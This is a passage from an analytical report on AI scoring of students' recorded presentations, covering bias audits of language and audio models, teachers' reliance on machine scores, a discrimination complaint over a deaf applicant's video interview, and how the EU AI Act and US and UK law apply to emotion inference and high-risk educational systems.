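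The paper calls this bias, but the speakers gave different talks. If topics differ between groups, ratings will differ even if viewers are perfectly fair. For example, a surgeon describing a new technique should not be as likely to be rated "courageous" as a refugee describing an escape.

The study is more useful as a comparison of three interventions: altering the data before training, changing the training itself, as ETS did, and adjusting the scores afterwards. Acharyya and colleagues used a model that predicted labels from the transcript and the number of views. Altering the data brought the ratios by race closer to 1 for most labels, and changing the training did the same for sex. Adjusting the predictions afterwards made no significant improvement.

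A ratio of 1 is a poor target by itself, because a program that assigned labels by tossing a coin would come close to it. The number of views is also an awkward input, since it reflects a speaker's fame and a student's classroom talk has no view count.

### Language and audio models since 2025

Few audits cover the kinds of model developers would choose today. None of the audits described here covers language or video models that score school pupils, or automated scoring of students' graded presentations.

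The closest audit to this topic involves university students in mock interviews. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score transcripts from 99 Indian students and 95 job seekers in Britain and Ireland, after removing names and places. Both models gave the Indian students lower scores for hireability, positive impression and storytelling. Median scores, out of 5, ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian students and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the job seekers. With sentence length, vocabulary and similar features held constant, the gap was still 0.44 points for hireability and 0.83 for storytelling.

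This could reflect bias against Indian English, but the groups differed in other ways. The Indian students were all 18 to 23, while half the others were 30 or older and probably had better stories about work. The other group also spoke English as a first language. No human scored the interviews, so nobody can calculate the most useful figure, the error gap at equal human scores. One item asked the models to judge from a transcript alone whether the interviewee "looked competent".

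Rao and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they inserted names suggesting a different sex, caste or region into 50 of the Indian transcripts and changed nothing else. The names had no reliable effect on GPT-4o's scores. This is reassuring about names, but a video reveals much more about a person.

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 audio models on recordings of different people reading the same sentences, so only the voice varied. In one task, the model played a hiring manager reviewing a candidate's interview response. The study measured how far the mix of the models' answers differed between groups of speakers, on a scale from 0 to 100. With two groups, a result of 2 means that changing 2% of one group's answers would make the two mixes identical.

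On the hiring task, the average was 1.9 for men and women and 2.3 for six groups of second-language speakers. When the models suggested hobbies for the speaker, the averages were 14.0 and 12.3, respectively. So a model can stereotype people by voice in casual conversation but do so much less when it judges them as candidates.

The small hiring figures may partly reflect the material. The speakers read neutral sentences or a set paragraph, so the models had very little to judge. Four models scored exactly zero in the main accent test, but a model that gave every candidate the same verdict would also score zero. Most of the 12 models were also small. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) found that two larger commercial live voice models still understand some accents less well than others, but it did not test skill scores.

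Tests of spoken English have a longer record of automated scoring than tests of soft skills, and researchers have begun to examine the scoring systems for bias. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) concerns systems that score second-language speakers. *Session-Level Spoken Language Assessment with a Multimodal Foundation Model via Multi-Target Learning* (2025) describes another system for scoring learners' speech but leaves fairness to future work. Even a thorough audit of language proficiency scores would not show whether a score for confidence or creativity is fair.

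Universities have started using such models on real coursework. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes oral exams at New York University in which a voice system questioned students and three language models graded the transcripts. The two classes had 36 and 37 students, so universities would have to pool results across many courses to compare groups of students.

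### Who is missing from the audits

Small samples limit nearly all these studies. The ETS accent comparison had 26 speakers in one group and 207 in the other, so the 95% interval around a standardised mean difference extends about 0.4 either way, and the audit could miss a gap large enough to matter to students. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 either way would require about 190 people in each group. Selection-rate ratios are just as unreliable in small samples. The top tenth of Booth and colleagues' matched sample is 52 people. If 23 are men and 29 are women, the ratio is 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule, but replacing one of the women with a man raises it to 0.86, which passes.

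Researchers often merge groups that are too small to analyze separately, which can hide bias completely. The ETS "non-white" group contained 51 Black speakers, 14 Asian speakers, 8 Hispanic speakers and 1 other. If a model scored the Black speakers 0.1 points too low on average and the remaining 23 about 0.22 points too high, the merged group would show no average error. Singhania and colleagues similarly put Hispanic candidates under "Others" and treated everyone in India as one race.

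The ETS and TED studies also relied on observers' judgments of speakers' race and sex. Perceived identity is reasonable for studying raters' prejudice, because raters react to what they perceive. It is less useful for showing how a system treats people who identify with a group but don't look or sound the way observers expect. A school could instead ask students how they identify, if it let them decline and kept the answers from anyone who marks their work.

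None of these audits compares scores by disability, an omission that matters especially for systems that score gaze, posture and pauses. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes disability bias in hiring software as underexamined, and says that people who belong to several marginalised groups tend to face greater disadvantages than those in one. Disabilities also vary so much that a single "disabled" category would hide important differences, so case-by-case checks with individual students may be more informative than group averages.

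Rules for filtering out unusable video exclude some people before the comparison starts. For their deep-learning model, Singhania and colleagues discarded any video in which the software found a face in fewer than 70% of the frames. Booth and colleagues kept an interview only if the software could extract measurements from at least four of its six videos. If the software fails to detect darker faces in dim rooms, or students who turn away from the lens, such rules remove the people it works worst for and make the remaining results look fairer. An audit should report how many recordings it dropped from each group.

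Biased reference scores are harder to deal with than these problems, because a larger sample doesn't help. The error gap and bounded group loss depend on the human ratings being right. The selection-rate ratio needs no human ratings, but treating a low ratio as bias means assuming that the groups are equally skilled. Developers can test the ratings by having different kinds of people score the same recordings. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring* (2022) uses this approach, with evaluators from two countries rating video interviews. If the groups of raters disagree about who did well, the audit's result depends on which group the developer trusts.

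A developer could avoid both assumptions by running the same answers, spoken in several accents, through the scoring software, as the English accent experiments did with human listeners. Lin and colleagues did something close to this with sentences read aloud, but none of the audits covered here has tested full answers to a speaking task this way.

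## Use in schools, complaints and the law

In July 2026, Legend.org, a New York company that develops AI for marking schoolwork, bought the Mastery Transcript Consortium from ETS. The consortium's schools replace grades with records of what students can do, including soft skills, and Legend plans to assess some of those skills from recorded presentations.

### Plans and working products

In The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026), Legend co-founder Matt Sornson says the planned tools will assess communication from recorded presentations. He also mentions models that analyse tone of voice, body language, posture and eye contact. Software would make "the first pass", and the teacher would always choose the final grade. The consortium has about 400 public and private schools.

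A preview copy of Legend's product page describes software that marks essays and handwritten work, and doesn't mention video. The ETS press release (2026) lists presentations among the work Legend's platform analyses, but doesn't specify whether these are video, slides or text. The new organisation, Mastery.org, will first focus on keeping the existing transcript running. None of these sources gives accuracy or fairness figures for scoring presentations.

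The transcript is also used in college admissions. Scott Looney, who founded the consortium and now chairs Mastery.org's advisory council, writes in *A Letter from Scott Looney* that more than 800 colleges accept students with one of the consortium's records. If a school put a machine-assisted communication rating in such a record, an admissions officer could read it years later without knowing how the school had produced it.

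Other products already handle recorded speech. Speakable's *AI Grading* advertises instant scores for spoken answers based on language-proficiency standards, so it mainly assesses how well students speak a language. Boise State University's *Rhetorix Lab* offers recorded video assessments with "AI-enhanced grading features". Echo360, an education technology company, markets video-based skills assessment to schools and businesses but doesn't say which cues its software uses.

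Some tools do not score the speaker's face or voice. *AISSA*, by Becerra, Gomez and Cobos, describes a system at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid that gives students rubric-based feedback on their slides before they present. Google's Vantage, a system of group tasks tested by Globerson and colleagues, scores transcripts. ETS is working with American states on ways to measure and record durable skills, and Missouri recently joined as a pilot state.

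None of these accounts shows that a school already grades pupils on gaze or facial movement. That could change quickly, because a developer whose model accepts video can add an eye-contact score with a line in the prompt.

### Whether teachers catch wrong scores

Sornson's assurance about the final grade matches common advice. TeachAI, an initiative that helps schools decide how to use AI, recommends that human educators always have the final say on evaluations of student work, according to Education Week (2025). But this protects a student only if the teacher notices a wrong score and changes it.

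Speakable tells teachers that they can review and adjust scores at any time and "skip the playback". A teacher who does both reviews a score without hearing the student. Legend advertises marking a class's written work in 15 minutes. Playing 30 two-minute talks takes an hour, so a teacher who spent 15 minutes on them could watch only seven in full. Sornson says the software will show teachers where to focus their efforts, but this helps only if it can flag the scores it got wrong.

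None of the school studies described here tests whether teachers correct wrong scores for recorded talks, but a medical study suggests they might not. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

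Teachers may do better because they know their students and can spot odd scores, or worse because a talk has no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm the right score, and a 3 often looks as reasonable as a 4. I expect teachers to catch absurd scores and miss most one-point errors, but that is a guess.

A school could measure this cheaply. Teachers would score some talks without help, and other teachers would score the same talks after seeing a machine score that is deliberately one point too low. The pull of the machine is then:

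(average unaided score − average score after seeing the machine's) / (average unaided score − machine score)

If teachers give a talk 4.0 unaided and 3.4 after seeing a machine score of 3, they have moved 0.6 of the 1-point gap towards the machine's score, a pull of 60%. A value near zero would mean that teachers judge independently. The school would have to discard the altered scores before giving students their marks.

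The rate at which teachers change scores in ordinary use can't replace this test, because a teacher who changes 2% of scores may have excellent software or may be accepting scores without checking them. High agreement between the machine's scores and the final grades is ambiguous for the same reason. If a developer trains the next version on those grades, the software will partly learn from its own earlier scores.

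The simplest protection is for the teacher to watch the talk and record a score before seeing the machine's. Doing this for every talk would lose most of the time that automated scoring saves, so a school might do it only for borderline grades and a random sample of the rest.

### HireVue stops analysing faces

HireVue used to analyse applicants' faces as well as their answers when it scored interviews. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the company's methods in 2019. HireVue left visual analysis out of new assessments from early 2020 and announced the decision in January 2021. It said software had become better at analysing language, so visual analysis no longer added enough to be worth including.

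The company reached this conclusion from its own data on job applicants and had also faced a lot of criticism, so its decision isn't independent evidence. The conclusion does fit the mock-interview results of Booth and colleagues, in which the visual channel was the weakest. A school being sold facial scoring could reasonably ask why a company with far more recordings gave it up.

### The complaint over a deaf applicant's interview

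Disputes continued after video images were dropped from the scoring. *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), by the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, concerns D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who had worked seasonally for the software company Intuit since 2019. In 2024 she applied for promotion to manager, and Intuit asked her to record a video interview on HireVue's platform.

D.K.'s lawyers say that parts of the spoken material had no subtitles and that Intuit did not provide the human captioning she had requested. After rejecting her, Intuit gave her feedback on her communication style, including advice to "practice active listening". In an account published by the ACLU of Florida, D.K. called the comment "deeply offensive".

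The lawyers also argue that speech recognition was likely to mistranscribe her deaf accent, so a second system would have scored an inaccurate transcript. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI-based assessment. Intuit also rejected the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

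If Friedman is right, no HireVue model scored the interview and the argument about an inaccurate transcript fails, but the allegation about captions remains. That allegation matters for schools too, because a deaf student who gets a spoken prompt without captions may answer the wrong question, and even a perfect scoring system would then give a low mark.

The complaint also alleges that Intuit used software separate from HireVue's to measure how closely D.K. followed scripts on customer calls. D.K. and her manager realised that it was getting her words wrong and reporting departures from the script that she hadn't made. Intuit kept the software and moved her from phone calls to text chat. If this account is accurate, her job changed because of the software even though she and her manager had found the error. A school therefore needs a rule for what happens after a teacher finds a faulty score,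 including whether the software stays in use for that student.

The ACLU of Colorado filed the complaint on 19 March 2025 with the state's civil rights division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Neither agency appears to have published a ruling. The EEOC generally keeps such cases confidential, so the lack of a published ruling is not evidence for either side. The EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on AI and discrimination, but HR Dive reports that the underlying laws still apply and that employers can be liable for tools they buy.

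### The European ban on inferring emotions

The European Union's AI Act goes further than anti-discrimination law by banning AI systems that infer people's emotions in education or at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and covers both sale and use. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawmakers cited the weak scientific basis for inferring emotions and the power that schools and employers hold over people.

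The European Commission explains the ban in guidelines that courts do not have to follow. It reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, but interprets that term broadly to include facial expressions, voice, posture and typing rhythm. The ban applies to public and private institutions, to online and classroom teaching, to students of any age, and to applicants during admissions.

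The exceptions are narrow. A therapeutic system must be a certified medical device, and general monitoring of wellbeing, motivation or satisfaction with learning does not qualify. The safety exception is for protecting life and health, so a college couldn't use it to detect cheating. The Commission does accept emotion recognition that assists autistic students or makes learning more accessible to blind or deaf students.

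An app that recognises emotions may be legal when someone chooses to use it at home to learn a language, but illegal when a school requires it. A teacher who sets such an app as homework could therefore bring its use under the ban.

### Four scores under the ban

The next table applies the guidelines to four scores a school might give a student for a recorded talk. These are interpretations, since no court ruling on such scores is known.

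| Score | Banned in a European school? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smile count: "You smiled six times" | No | Adding "you seemed happy" |
| Stress label from face or voice | Almost certainly | A real medical or safety purpose |
| Confidence score from gaze and voice | Probably, but unsettled | Whether the score describes a feeling or only delivery |
| Communication score from the transcript alone | No | Adding measurements of the voice or face |

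The Commission says that observing a smile is not emotion recognition, and gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile. Concluding that someone is happy is emotion recognition. A system that adds half a point to a communication score for smiling but never names an emotion falls between the two. The developer could say that audiences like smiles. But if the developer wrote in the design documents that smiles indicate enthusiasm, a regulator would have good grounds to call the half-point an inference about emotion.

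The Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a company might argue that its stress label describes a physical state too. The Commission's examples make that argument difficult. The Commission considers it prohibited to detect anxiousness in students, or for employers to measure anxiety from stress levels without a specific danger to justify it.

**Confidence score.** Confidence is not among the emotions the Act lists, but the list is open-ended. The Commission reads "emotions" widely and warns companies not to avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. A message such as "you felt unsure" therefore looks illegal. ETS's experimental model of projected confidence is harder to classify because its developers trained it to predict how confident a speaker would seem to annotators. They could argue that it measures an impression rather than a feeling. I think that argument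 is weaker once a school shows a student the word "confidence", because most people will read it as a description of how they felt. A score for pace and pauses, labelled "delivery", would be much easier to defend.

The Commission says the ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text, because text is not biometric data. Its example is an article, but a plain transcript of a talk should count as text too, even though software produced it from a voice. The ban could apply if the developer adds labels for pitch or facial expression to the transcript, as SapienAI does. SapienAI's instruction that a neutral face means "Calm/Disengaged" would be hard to defend in a European university.

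The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies several points that the guidelines leave open, including whether the ban covers mood and whether it covers systems for which emotion recognition is only a secondary function. The second question could easily arise with a general model that takes video. A teacher might ask it to assess only the structure of a talk and also get back an inference about emotion, such as "you seemed nervous at the start".

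The definition of biometric data is also disputed. The AI Act's definition, unlike the one in European data protection law, does not require that the data can identify a particular person. The Commission applies this broader definition, but one of the Act's recitals says that the term should be interpreted in the light of data protection law. If a court chose the narrower definition, many systems that analyse expressions but cannot identify anyone would fall outside the ban.

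The Commission's exception for practice tools is also uncertain. It allows emotion recognition in role-play, such as training actors or teachers, if the results cannot affect anyone's evaluation or certification. A mock-interview tool whose results only the student can see might qualify. But the Act itself contains no exception for practice, so a court could reject the Commission's. A college that relied on the exception would at least need to keep the results from anyone who grades the student.

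### High-risk systems

A scoring system that is not banned may still count as high-risk, in which case it is legal but must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026) lists the educational uses in this category, including deciding who gets access to education, evaluating learning outcomes and monitoring students during tests. If the smile count or the transcript score contributed to a grade, the system would probably be high-risk.

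A practice tool may not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude a learning app that does not lead to accreditation, but include systems that decide whether a school accepts someone. Software that students use to rehearse could therefore become high-risk when the school uses it to grade them. The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that national regulators are expected to follow them.

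Legend describes its software as a "first pass", and the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment. However, under the European Union's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, listed systems are always high-risk if they profile people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. Rating a student's communication or collaboration looks very much like profiling, so a company that offered such a first pass in Europe would probably struggle to claim the exemption.

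The Act also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The test of how much automated scores influence teachers would be a practical way to check whether a school's reviewers resist that tendency.

Schools will have to wait for these protections because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties for listed uses such as education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the changes took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not delay the existing bans, so the stress label is already illegal.

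Under the amended Act, a system already on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, and the company can keep selling the same system to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. That deadline would probably cover many state schools but not private ones. It isn't clear whether replacing the language model inside a scoring product counts as a significant design change. I think it should, because a newer model can agree much less well with human graders, as SapienAI's developers found for vocal expression.

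### Using sensitive data to find bias

Checking whether a system marks down disabled students requires knowing which students are disabled. European data protection law restricts the use of data on disability and ethnic origin. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data, in exceptional cases, to find and correct bias.

The 2026 amendments extended this permission to the organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. A school can now rely on it in some circumstances, though the European Union sets strict conditions:

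- The check must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job.
- The school must limit access to the data, protect it, for example by replacing names with codes, and not pass it to anyone else.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
- It must record why it needed the data.

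The legal basis is the public interest in detecting bias, and consent is not required. The European Disability Forum had objected to the lack of a consent requirement. The case for the change is that students who decline to take part may differ from those who agree, and losing even a few people from a small group can make its results meaningless.

The ban on passing data to others may make the permission less useful, because few schools have the 190 or so deaf or autistic students needed for a reasonably precise audit. Each school could calculate its own results and share only the averages and group sizes, but averages from very small groups can reveal individuals. The amendments also don't require schools to look for bias, so a school breaks no rule by never checking a practice tool.

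### American and British rules for learners

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general ban on inferring students' emotions, so learners there have to rely mainly on disability, discrimination and privacy law.

American public schools and other schools that receive federal money may not discriminate against disabled students and must make reasonable changes for them. Federal rules for colleges require course examinations to reflect what a student has achieved, not an impairment of sensory, manual or speaking skills, unless the test is meant to measure those skills. A history department that used a video score to test knowledge of the Civil War could break this rule if a stutter lowered the mark. A public speaking course would have a stronger defence, but it would still have to show that fluent speech is part of the skill it teaches.

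Legend promises on its product page to comply with FERPA and COPPA, the two main American privacy laws for schools, but a company can obey both and still give inaccurate scores. FERPA lets parents, and students once they turn 18 or enter college, see education records and ask for corrections. It is little help in challenging a mark, because it covers errors in recording a grade and not the judgement behind it. COPPA limits what online services may collect from children under 13, and its rules now expressly cover facial templates and voiceprints.

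In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires schools and universities to make reasonable adjustments for disabled students. Natasha Abrahart, a physics student at the University of Bristol who had social anxiety, took her own life in 2018. In 2022 a court applying the Act found that the university had discriminated against her by failing to adjust its oral assessments, and the High Court upheld the decision in 2024. The courts treated speaking in front of others as one way of testing her scientific work, so the university had to consider alternatives. As under the American rules, much depends on whether the school is assessing communication itself or using a talk to assess something else.

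British data protection law gives people extra rights when a significant decision about them is made without meaningful human involvement. They must be able to learn about the decision, contest it and have a person intervene. A failing course grade could well count as significant. A teacher who clicks "accept" on 30 scores without watching any of the talks might not count as meaningfully involved. If so, the school would owe its students these safeguards.

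England's exams regulator, Ofqual, doesn't accept AI as the sole marker of a student's work for national qualifications. Its rules don't cover ordinary classroom marks. A school could therefore include a video score in an end-of-term report, even though it couldn't use that score as the only mark for a regulated qualification.
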